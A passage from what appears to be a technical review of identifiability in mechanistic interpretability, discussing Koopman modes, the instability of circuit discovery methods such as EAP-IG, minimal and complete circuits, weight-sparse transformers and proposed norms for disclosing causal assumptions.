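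Also, attention can only add to the observables in the fitted equation. Suppose one observable is $x^2$ and attention adds $u$ to $x$. The new value is $x^2+2ux+u^2$, where $2ux$ depends on the product of the state and the input. No fixed matrices $A$ and $B$ can reproduce that term, although it averages to zero if $u$ has mean zero and is independent of $x$.

Depth also differs from time in that each layer has its own weights. A single matrix fitted to all layers predicted held-out activations 16% to 39% worse than a separate matrix for each layer. Dhor and Chen therefore report a separate set of eigenvalues for each layer. An eigenvalue of 0.9 at layer 6 means that some combination of observables shrinks by 10% at that layer, but it may not shrink at the same rate in later layers.

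### What the eigenvalues can and cannot predict

Dhor and Chen call each eigenvalue's eigenvector a Koopman mode and translate it back into a direction in the residual stream. They tested whether these modes capture the name task in GPT-2 small by deleting the most important ones at layer 9 and measuring how much the model's preference for the right name fell. For comparison, they deleted the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most.

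| Directions deleted | Koopman modes | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% | 60% |
| 32 | 41% | 67% |

Random directions never removed more than 7%, so the modes carry information about the task, but principal components were a better guide to it. The modes also did not align with the known heads in the circuit. When the researchers picked the 16 most important modes from different samples of data, the subspaces they spanned had a median agreement of only 0.29. A set of eigenvalues can thus converge even though the few modes one would call a circuit keep changing.

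Comparing models raised a different problem. Dhor and Chen had proposed calling two models distinct if their eigenvalues differed by more than the sampling error. As a control, they compared three Pythia-160M models that differed only in their random seeds, at three depths. All nine comparisons met this criterion, and even the closest pair differed by 4.6 times the sampling error.

Two seeds may produce different dynamics, so a difference between their eigenvalues does not prove the eigenvalues wrong. But the researchers fitted a separate dictionary to each model, and a mismatch between dictionaries would also separate the eigenvalues, however much data they used. Pairs of seeds were usually closer together than pairs from different model families. The distances are therefore informative as a ranking, but they do not test whether two models work in the same way.

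Dhor and Chen also use their theory to explain why sparse autoencoders are unstable. The usual training objective involves only one layer and does not require the features to be closed under the next layer's update, so it does not enforce invariance. They conclude that instability is a structural consequence of the objective. This conclusion is too strong. Their theorem about eigenvalues requires invariance, but a dictionary that violates it can still be unique under the classical conditions for sparse dictionaries, which do not involve a second layer.

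Their own experiment is consistent with this. When they added a penalty for violating invariance, the eigenvalues from two halves of the data moved 41% closer together. But the features from different seeds became less alike, and their average best cosine similarity fell from 0.53 to 0.43.

### Identifiable and legible

Dhor and Chen's central conclusion is that "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object". By the identifiable object they mean the eigenvalues and modes, and principal components serve as the legible alternative. Their supporting theorem compares the two sets of directions. Principal components are always perpendicular, but the eigenvectors of a matrix need not be. For example,

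$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&4\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvectors $(1,0)$ and $(10,-1)$, which are only about six degrees apart. Two perpendicular directions cannot both be eigenvectors of this matrix. In all three models, the eigenvectors of the fitted matrix were far from perpendicular, so the modes and the principal components could not coincide.

The theorem shows that the two sets of directions differ, but not that only one set is identifiable. Principal components are also unique up to sign if the coordinates are fixed and the activations vary by a different amount along each component. A general change of coordinates changes the principal components but not the eigenvalues. But whether the eigenvectors are perpendicular also depends on the coordinates, because using the eigenvectors as axes makes $A$ diagonal without changing any eigenvalue.

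The experiments measured how well a few directions accounted for the model's choice of name, not whether people could understand those directions. The advantage of principal components also depended on what was being predicted. When the researchers used a few directions at one layer to predict the whole stream at a later layer, principal components were clearly better one layer ahead, but the two methods were nearly equal nine layers ahead.

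## How stable is a discovered circuit when data are limited?

Researchers usually search for a circuit in a language model using a few hundred or a few thousand prompts. Those prompts may not single out one circuit, even if perfect data would. Engineers treat this question of practical identifiability separately from structural identifiability because the remedies differ.

### A nearly flat valley

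Perfect data determine $a$ and $b$ in the earlier network $y=b\tanh(ax)$, apart from a joint change of sign. Suppose the true values are $a=0.2$ and $b=5$, but the experimenter can test only $x=0.5$ and $x=1$, with a typical measurement error of 0.02.

| Weights | Output at $x=0.5$ | Output at $x=1$ | Output at $x=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0.2$, $b=5$ | 0.498 | 0.987 | 4.8 |
| $a=0.1$, $b=9.92$ | 0.496 | 0.989 | 7.6 |

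At the inputs she can test, the two settings give outputs that differ by less than 0.003. If we plot the misfit to the data against $a$ and $b$, both settings lie in a long valley with an almost flat floor.

Profile likelihood measures how tightly the data constrain a parameter such as $a$. The experimenter fixes $a$ at a series of values, refits $b$ each time, and records how much worse the fit becomes. The values that do not worsen the fit beyond a statistical threshold form a confidence interval. Here she would need to repeat each measurement about 140 times to reject $a=0.1$ at the usual 95% level. With ten repetitions, she could not reject even values of $a$ just above zero, so she would have no upper limit on $b$. A single measurement at $x=10$ would rule out $a=0.1$. For the linear network $y=bax$, the profile is flat, so neither repetition nor new inputs would narrow the interval.

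Engineers call a model "sloppy" if data determine a few combinations of its parameters precisely and the rest hardly at all. In this example, raising both weights by 1% changes the output at $x=1$ by about 2%, while raising $a$ by 1% and lowering $b$ by 1% changes it by about 0.04%. The 12 undetectable directions in Konda's small attention network were sloppy in this sense.

### From prompts to a circuit

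In circuit discovery, the researcher knows the weights and uses prompts to estimate which edges matter. Many methods score every edge and keep the highest-scoring ones. An edge's exact score on one prompt is the change in the output when she patches the edge, replacing its value with the one from a second, corrupted prompt. She then averages the edge's scores over prompts. Scoring all of GPT-2 small's edges this way on 1,000 prompts would take more than 32 million patched runs.

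Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the scores from gradients instead. The version with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $m$ steps between the clean prompt $x$ and the corrupted prompt $x'$:

$$\mathrm{score}(e)\approx\big(a_e(x')-a_e(x)\big)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_e}\bigg|_{x+\frac km(x'-x)}.$$

Here $a_e$ is the value that edge $e$ carries and $L$ is the output measure, such as the difference between two names' logits.

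Because each edge is either kept or removed at a cut-off, small errors in the scores can cause large changes in the circuit. Suppose there is room for only one of two edges. Their true average scores are 0.50 and 0.49, and each score varies independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.25. The weaker edge scores higher in about 39% of samples of 100 prompts, but in fewer than 1% of samples of 10,000 prompts. If the true scores were equal, each edge would be chosen about half the time, however many prompts were used.

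### Resampled prompts, paraphrases and settings

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured this instability in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama. The tasks were the name task, subject-verb agreement, and completing a range of dates with a later year. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was typically about half the mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added noise to the existing variation between prompts.

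They then reran the whole EAP-IG search on altered data. For the bootstrap, they made 100 datasets by drawing prompts from the original set with replacement. They also generated new prompts and paraphrased existing ones. The table averages the five model-task combinations that they report for all three changes. It excludes subject-verb agreement because they did not paraphrase it. Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

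| Change to the data | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 43% | 38% |
| New prompts | 75% | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 80% | 15% |

Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did. For Llama-3.2-1B on the name task, the circuit error was 66% with the bootstrap and 15% with new prompts. Resampling alone should not cause so large a gap, so the experiments probably also differed in some other way, perhaps in their original datasets. The bootstrap figures are good evidence that circuits vary, but weaker evidence of how much of the variation comes from sampling.

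The discovered circuit also depended on the settings. On the date task in the instruction-tuned Llama, six of seven configurations gave a circuit error of 19% or 20%, yet their overlap with the most typical circuit ranged from 9% to 100%. On the name task, the lowest overlap was 7%, but those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Because these circuits were so poor, their low overlap doesn't show that several good circuits exist.

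Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven analysis choices together on GPT-2 small's name task, following a plan fixed in advance. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and the median overlap between two circuits was 4%. Mahale also turned each circuit into a short description of the kind a company might file with a regulator. The most common description was a widely distributed circuit in the early layers (41% of circuits), followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers (28%).

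More prompts would probably not have resolved this disagreement. Two descriptions differed 73.2% of the time, and using the same sample of prompts reduced this only to 73.1%. Using the same evaluation metric reduced it to 59.4%. However, a third of the circuits had just ten edges, and circuits that small selected the right name about as often as expected by chance. Much of the variation is therefore among circuits that do not explain the behaviour.

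### How much of the variation comes from the estimator?

EAP-IG can rank edges wrongly even with unlimited prompts. Suppose an edge's value rises steadily from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path between two prompts and then stays at 1, and its contribution to the output is the square of that value. The edge's true effect is 1. The gradient averages 1 in the first half and equals 2 in the second, so EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 1.5. EAP-IG would therefore rank it above an edge with a linear effect of 1.2, even though the second edge has the larger true effect.

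In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) correct this with a method called CEAP, which weights each gradient by how much the edge's value changes during that step. CEAP gives 1 in the example. They tested it on GPT-2 and Pythia models, drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task and comparing the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped across the four sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. Both methods used the same models and prompts, so any variation that CEAP removed had come from the estimator.

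Wu and colleagues used a better estimator to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits still formed two groups that matched the sentence templates, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

A mixed dataset can hide such differences. If the model uses one route on half the prompts and another on the other half, every large sample will give a circuit containing both routes, even though the model never uses both on a single prompt. This may be one reason the circuits changed so little when Méloux and colleagues paraphrased their prompts.

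Some apparent instability comes from the way researchers score a circuit. A common measure divides the circuit's change in output between two prompts by the full model's change. If the model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the ratio is 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that such small changes in the model's output explained most of the extreme scores on individual prompts.

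### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can also be stable because it contains parts that the model needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five models and six tasks, ranging from addition to multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of nodes with the highest EAP-IG scores. They defined the task's circuit as the nodes selected for at least half of the prompts. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the nodes, and once with individual MLP neurons.

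Consistency is the share of each prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is how much more accuracy the model loses on a task when the researchers ablate that task's circuit than when they ablate another task's.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity (average) | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but barely task-specific. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks. The other three were heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Addition was an exception. Removing the components that distinguished its circuit from another task's reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by an average of 25% on the other tasks.

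The neuron circuits were inconsistent. They were specific, except that ablating the circuit for the name task did not reduce accuracy on that task. The low consistency may arise because a model uses different neurons to add 23 and 45 than to add 71 and 12, or because scores from a single prompt are too noisy to rank some 300,000 neurons. The experiment does not separate these explanations. In Gemma-2-2B, features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons. The features an autoencoder learns can also change with its training seed.

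Li and Subramani repeated the study with relevance patching instead of EAP-IG as the scoring method and found the same broad contrast. But at the level of attention heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23%, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Agreement across prompts therefore depends partly on the scoring method.

### Certified Circuits

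Instead of measuring stability after the fact, one can build it into the search. The procedure that Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, propose works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset independently with probability $p$.
2. Run the discovery method on the remaining examples.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component (a neuron or an edge) appears.
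4. Include a component if its share of the runs is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, and exclude it if it is absent from a share reliably above $\tau$. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone changes $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$, a run deletes all of them and so uses the same data as before. The changes can therefore shift a component's share by at most $1-p^r$. A component with a share above $\tau$ keeps its majority if $\tau-(1-p^r)\ge\tfrac12$, which means

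$$r\le\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}.$$

The guarantee covers one changed example with $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, and 50 with $p=0.99$ and $\tau=0.9$. But Anani and colleagues used 100 training prompts for each language task, so at $p=0.99$ a run uses one prompt on average. An edge that passes then is roughly one that circuit discovery would select from almost any single prompt.

The theorem states that every certified decision stays the same, but the proof shows only that the majority decision does. With $p=0.6$, changing one example could lower a component's share from 0.96 to 0.56. The component would still have a majority, but the method would abstain and drop it. The proof therefore rules out a switch from "include" to "exclude", but it does not guarantee an identical circuit.

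The certificate does not guarantee that a circuit is faithful to the network either. On three language tasks, certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 38% to 75% fewer edges. On a set of difficult photographs, certified circuits reached 94% accuracy, ordinary circuits 60%, and the full network only 7%. The researchers tested each circuit only on photographs of its own class, so a circuit that always output that class would have scored 100%. Given these accuracies, the certified circuits must have given a different answer from the network on at least 87% of the photographs. They therefore do not explain the network's behaviour on those images, though they may be good detectors of a class.

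### Noisy estimates or several good circuits?

Méloux and colleagues point out that instability is consistent with several circuits fitting equally well but does not prove that they do. In the example with scores of 0.50 and 0.49, one ranking is correct, and the discovered circuit changes only because the sample is small.

Stability does not prove uniqueness either. In the network with $h_1=x$ and $h_2=5x$, a search that sets units to zero and always tries to remove $h_2$ first will return $h_1$ alone for every sample. That result could receive a certificate, although $h_2$ alone works just as well. Similarly, for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found the same circuit, apparently a single edge, in every bootstrap sample. This easily passes the 80% overlap that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Yet a variant of EAP-IG found a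 21-edge circuit that did not include that edge and had an error of 5%, compared with 6% for the single-edge circuit.

A researcher can test whether sampling noise causes the variation by rerunning the search with more prompts, one template at a time, and replacing estimated scores with exact ones where feasible. If the overlap between circuits approaches 100%, noise caused the earlier variation. If it levels off below 100%, something else contributes. She can also keep the prompts fixed and change only an arbitrary choice, such as the order in which the search considers edges, as Chen and colleagues did with ACDC. Any differences between the resulting circuits cannot come from sampling.

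Testing whether a stable circuit is unique requires searching for alternatives. The closest counterpart of profile likelihood is to search again for the best circuit without a given edge, then compare the two circuits on new prompts. If the second circuit does as well, the data do not determine whether that edge belongs. The comparison needs enough prompts, because a circuit that is wrong 1% of the time has a 13% chance of making no mistakes on 200 prompts.

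If two circuits both perform well, a researcher can test each on the prompts used to find the other. Makou and colleagues did this with repeated searches on the word-copying task. In the largest Pythia model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits found for the same word-frequency range. Yet across the five models, circuits kept on average 99% to 102% of their accuracy on prompts from another search. This is better evidence about rival circuits than the GPT-2 results in *Explanation Multiplicity*, because in all but the smallest Pythia model, every circuit retained at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale objects that the GPT-2 circuits were not interchangeable, because two circuits were right on the same prompts barely more often than chance would predict. But circuits that answered at random would give the same result, and the largest GPT-2 circuits agreed on 92%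 of prompts.

Researchers could check this more directly in small networks where they can list every perfect circuit. They could run EAP-IG on many samples and see whether its results vary more in networks with more perfect circuits.

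## Which added assumptions would make a circuit unique?

An engineer with an unidentifiable model can add assumptions, add sensors, or report only the parameter combinations that the data determine. An interpretability researcher with several perfect circuits would not be helped by another sensor, but she can accept a narrower class of circuits, train a different network, or report only what all the perfect circuits have in common.

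As discussed earlier, restricting alignment maps to rotations separated two candidate algorithms, and penalizing violations of invariance stabilized a dictionary's eigenvalues but not its features. The most common restriction is to prefer the smallest circuit.

### The smallest circuit

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define four meanings of "smallest" and illustrate them with a six-node network that takes two true-or-false inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Node $v_1$ computes $x_2$, nodes $v_2$ and $v_3$ each compute $x_1$, nodes $v_4$ and $v_5$ each compute $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, and $v_6$ is always false. The output is true when an odd number of the nodes are true. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$. If a removed node counts as false, 16 of the 64 possible circuits match the full network on every input.

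| Standard | Requirement for a perfect circuit | Circuits that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some node breaks it | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No perfect circuit has fewer nodes | 1 |

The subset-minimal circuits are $v_1$ alone and four pairs, such as $v_2$ with $v_4$. Requiring the fewest nodes leaves only $v_1$, but this criterion doesn't always select a unique circuit. In the earlier network with $h_1=x$ and $h_2=5x$, each unit alone is a perfect circuit under zero ablation, so two one-unit circuits tie.

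Resampling broke that tie, but it cannot break all of them. Suppose three units each record whether $x$ is positive, and the network outputs the majority value. Any two units determine the output, whatever value we give the third, but one unit alone does not. Each of the three pairs is therefore a smallest circuit, and no unit belongs to all three. This rules out any general theorem that the smallest circuit is unique.

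Finding a smallest circuit is also hard. ACDC and similar programs remove parts one at a time and keep each removal that does not impair performance. In the six-node network, such a search removes only $v_6$, whatever order it tries the nodes in, because removing any one of the other five changes the output. It therefore returns a five-node circuit, although a single node would be enough.

Hadad and colleagues proved that this kind of search does reach a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a passing circuit never makes it fail. The six-node network violates this condition because $v_1$ passes alone but fails when $v_2$ is added.

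GPT-2 also appears to violate this assumption. Without the three-edge chain that Chen and colleagues isolated, the full model gets most of the name task wrong, so it must fail on at least one of the two orders in which the names can appear. But each order has a sparse circuit that works without those edges. So for at least one order, a small circuit succeeds where a much larger network that contains it fails.

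A researcher can choose a test that is monotonic by construction. The test requires the circuit to match the network on every input in some region. On its reference inputs, the circuit must also match the network when the removed nodes are set to any values they could take on a region at least as large. The proof also assumes that every mixture of those values can arise from some input.

Checking a circuit across a whole region of inputs takes much longer than testing it on samples. Hadad and colleagues tried both on small networks that classify handwritten digits. Testing sample inputs took 0.3 seconds and produced circuits of about 13 neurons, but only 19% of them stayed within the allowed error throughout a small neighbourhood of their inputs. Finding circuits with a mathematical guarantee for the whole neighbourhood took ten minutes and produced circuits of about 16 neurons. The guarantee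 covers the accuracy of the circuit found, but doesn't show whether other circuits would also pass.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding a smallest sufficient circuit in an MLP is computationally intractable in general, even if the circuit has to work for only one input. Many such problems remain hard even if an approximate answer is enough. It is also hard to count the circuits, or to find a small set of components such that every sufficient circuit contains at least one of them.

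Quasi-minimal circuits are an exception. We can put the nodes in any order and look for a point where the circuit fails without the next node and passes with it. A binary search finds such a point among 1,024 nodes in about ten tests. But all 16 perfect circuits in the six-node network are quasi-minimal, so requiring quasi-minimality rules out none of them.

The hardness results concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may be easier to analyze. Proving that a smallest circuit is unique still takes more than proving that it is minimal, because a researcher must also show that no other circuit of the same size passes the same test.

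### Completeness

A researcher could also require completeness, which can be tested by deleting the circuit and checking whether the rest of the network fails. This test is too weak to identify a unique circuit. Chen and colleagues found 20 circuits for the name task that pass it, and only 11 of the 7,382 edges used across these circuits appeared in all 20.

Wang and colleagues' stricter test ablates the same nodes in both the circuit and the network, then compares the two. If we require exact agreement for every possible set of ablated nodes, and always ablate a given node to the same fixed value, there is exactly one smallest circuit.

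The proof is short. Write $f(S)$ for the function that the network computes when we keep only the nodes in $S$. A circuit $C$ is complete in this sense if

$$f(S\cap C)=f(S)\quad\text{for every set of nodes } S.$$

Removing a node $i$ outside $C$ from any $S$ does not change $S\cap C$, so it does not change $f(S)$. So $C$ must contain every node whose removal changes $f(S)$ for some $S$. Those nodes are also enough by themselves, since we can remove all the others one by one without changing the function.

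In the network with $h_1$ and $h_2$, this standard selects the pair. In the six-node network it selects $v_1$ to $v_5$, including the four nodes that cancel, and in GPT-2 small it would include the backup heads. The result is unique because it leaves out only components that never matter. In a real model, nearly every component probably shifts the logits a little in some context, so a circuit that had to match the logits exactly would include almost the whole network.

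Allowing a small error makes the circuit smaller but no longer unique. If ten nodes each add 0.1 to the output and we accept errors of up to 0.3, we can drop any three of them, which gives 120 equally small circuits.

### Splitting the weights

The tests in *Which Circuit is it?* determined which neurons belonged to a circuit but not which edges. The tests all changed activations, and *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* suggests that progress may require working with the weights instead.

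Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write the network's full list of weights as a sum of components. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input.

A layer that copies two numbers shows what these demands can settle:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

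For the input $(3,0)$, the first split needs one component and the second needs both, so the first is better on data where only one number is nonzero at a time. If the inputs point in all directions, almost every input needs both components under either split, so neither is better. As with sparse dictionaries, uniqueness depends on the data, and the three demands do not guarantee it.

The method was also hard to scale, because each component is as large as the network's entire list of weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses smaller subcomponents. Researchers can group these into full components afterwards, but they would also need to justify how they group them.

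### Training networks with fewer connections

Researchers who train the network themselves can try to produce one with fewer possible circuit explanations. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, tried this with small MLPs on Boolean tasks. One method was L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. Another was orthogonalisation, which discourages duplicate weight vectors by pushing them to be perpendicular.

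There was reason to expect the L1 penalty to help. Suppose a signal passes through weights $a$ and $b$ with a product of 6. The penalty $a+b$ is smallest when both equal $\sqrt6$, giving a total of about 4.9. Two parallel routes that contribute 3 each would have a total penalty of at least 6.9, so the penalty favours a single route.

In the experiments, however, both methods correlated only weakly with uniqueness, and widening the hidden layer significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits. The correlation may be weak because an L1 penalty can leave many weights tiny but not exactly zero. Each tiny weight is still an edge, and including or omitting it gives another circuit.

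Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoided tiny weights by setting all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could reach a target loss with all other nodes fixed at their average values.

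The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary dense models with the same training loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes the two types, and an attention head carries the type to the end of the string. The main components have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Ablating the circuits' nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

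Fewer edges mean fewer candidate circuits, but Gao and colleagues don't count the alternatives or prove that there are none. They merged duplicate nodes by hand in a few cases, so some redundancy remained. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) also reports signs of redundancy, in 20-neuron circuits that each predict one word in a children's story. Ablating the circuit cut the word's probability at least fivefold for 11 of 16 prompts. For some of the others, much of the probability remained, which suggests that another route supports the same word. Wu and colleagues examined one of Gao and colleagues' published models, with 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million, and found that it still used different circuits for different sentence templates.

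The strongest objection is that pruning a model to find a circuit may produce a behaviour the model was never trained to have. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits. Drori then tested a nonsense task in which a sentence about a man should continue with "is" and one about a woman with "when". A pruned model with about 30 nodes did this correctly more than 95% of the time, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about ten nodes. If pruning can make a model perform a nonsense task, a small and accurate circuit is weak evidence about how the original model works.

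Drori mostly used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation used by Gao and colleagues, but concedes that mean ablation might have been more faithful. The results count against the pruning method, not sparse training itself. In a comment on the post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition reports the same problem in that field. In a very large graph, one can produce almost any result by deleting nodes whose effects cancel in the right way. The commenter's remedy is to ablate random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the other nodes, so that a circuit cannot depend on one convenient combination.

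Even a unique circuit in a sparse model would not settle how a dense model works. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so sparse models are unlikely to replace dense ones. Making an existing model sparse can also change its mechanism. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained GPT-2 to use fewer attention connections. On the name task and a task about comparing numbers, only 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same before and after retraining.

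Deleting weights from a trained model may not even shrink its circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that circuits in a vision transformer contained 7.3% of the attention heads and MLP units before pruning and 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points more afterwards.

### Reporting what the valid circuits share

Suppose an input $x$ passes to a unit $a=x$, which feeds three units, $p=a$, $q=5a$ and $r=a$. The network outputs "yes" when $p+q$ is positive and ignores $r$. Its six edges give 64 possible circuits, of which 14 are perfect under zero ablation.

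| Edges | Perfect circuits that contain them | What the researcher can claim |
|---|---|---|
| $x\to a$ | All | The task fails without this edge |
| $a\to p$ and $p\to$ output | Some | A sufficient route from $a$, needed only if the route through $q$ is cut |
| $a\to q$ and $q\to$ output | Some | A sufficient route from $a$, needed only if the route through $p$ is cut |
| $a\to r$ | Some, but none that is subset-minimal | The edge plays no part in this task |

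She can report all of this by stating that the signal must reach $a$, and then at least one of two routes must be intact. That statement is unique even though the circuit is not. She would be wrong to call the route through $p$ either "the mechanism" or irrelevant.

If a test is monotonic, a researcher can easily check whether every valid circuit contains a given edge by deleting that edge from the full network. If the network still passes, what remains is a valid circuit. If it fails, every smaller circuit without the edge fails too. Without monotonicity, this check can give the wrong answer. In the six-node network, deleting $v_1$ breaks the output, yet $v_2$ and $v_4$ make a perfect circuit without it.

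She also has to test edges in groups. Deleting any single edge of the three-edge chain in GPT-2 did little damage, but Chen and colleagues found that deleting any two did about as much damage as deleting all three. Calling each edge dispensable would therefore be accurate for each edge alone but wrong for any two together. Similarly, no unit in the majority-vote network belongs to every valid circuit, but she can report that any two units suffice.

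In a large model, a researcher sees only the circuits that her search returns. Makou and colleagues suggest running the search several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. On both subject-verb agreement and their word-copying task, this core kept nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. The method is a sensible way to remove noise, but if a network has two routes, as the one with $h_1$ and $h_2$ does, a search that always favours one route will return that route in every run.

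As a search finds more circuits, the set of edges they all share can shrink but not grow. The two GPT-2 circuits with little overlap shared 96 edges, while the 20 circuits shared 11. Those 11 edges alone were still enough to choose the right name more than 90% of the time. A researcher still has to search for a circuit that works without a given edge before calling that edge indispensable.

### Is uniqueness needed?

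A pragmatist would say an explanation only has to predict what the network does and help people change it. On this view, two circuits that do both equally well are both good explanations. Chen and colleagues similarly think that discovered circuits are meaningful and have real causal effects, but that each is one realisation among many.

The weight-sparse models are good evidence for this view. One circuit tracks how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list should dilute the average, and the full model did fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

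They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. Neither result required proving that the circuit was unique.

Critics reply that rival circuits may give the same outputs on the inputs used to find them but different outputs elsewhere. In an example from Drori, the task was to complete sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" with "her", the pronoun that matches the gender of the first name. In all the prompts used for pruning, the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different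 random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. On sentences with two names of the same gender, many of those 77 circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer, while the full model was right 81% of the time.

The circuits failed the pragmatist's own test of prediction, so their failure doesn't show that prediction is the wrong standard. It does show why looking for rival circuits is useful even to someone who doesn't care about uniqueness. When two circuits disagree on an input, researchers know to test that input next. Until they find the rival, they may have no reason to try two names of the same gender.

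Some competing circuit explanations give the same output for every input and differ only in their intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies transcoders that replace a model's MLP blocks with sparse features. In a Boolean network with a known mechanism, the transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. Its output matched the network's, but the intermediate steps were missing. Such an account could be enough for predicting outputs but could mislead someone who wants to edit an intermediate step.

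Controlling a network using a single circuit is harder than predicting its answers. In the six-edge network, a person who knows only the route through $p$ can predict every answer. But if she cuts that route to stop the network from outputting "yes", its answers don't change, because the route through $q$ still works. To control the output, she needs to know about both routes, but she doesn't need a unique circuit.

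### Disclosing the assumptions

In econometrics, a causal claim is "identified" if stated assumptions and the data together determine the effect. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should state such assumptions too. They object that researchers report a good score, such as high faithfulness, as if it showed that the proposed mechanism was the cause. The dormant pathways described earlier are one reason a score alone does not establish this.

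None of the 30 papers examined to support the argument had a section devoted to identification assumptions. By a strict rule, 19 of the papers used a validation score in place of such assumptions, and by a looser rule, 26 did.

The audit is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Lin and Liu chose a small sample deliberately rather than at random, and they say it cannot show how common the problem is. The two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper contains a particular section. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on how far papers disclosed their assumptions.

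A smaller audit, with only one coder, did search the main text of ten papers. It also found no section dedicated to assumptions, though six papers discussed theirs in part. Whether the assumptions appear somewhere and whether anyone tested them matter more than whether they have their own section. The ten papers still did poorly by that measure, since none contained what Lin and Liu count as a full test that could prove its assumptions wrong.

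They propose that a paper should:

- state in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
- name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
- test each core assumption, show how the conclusions depend on it, or say what finding would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

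Lin and Liu consider three objections to the disclosure norm. Some researchers see interpretability as engineering, and Lin and Liu reply that the norm applies only to papers that use causal language. Others may find formal disclosure premature, but the norm does not prescribe any particular theory of causation. The most practical worry is that authors will paste in standard paragraphs. Lin and Liu answer that reviewers should look for real tests, which requires reviewers to have enough time and knowledge.

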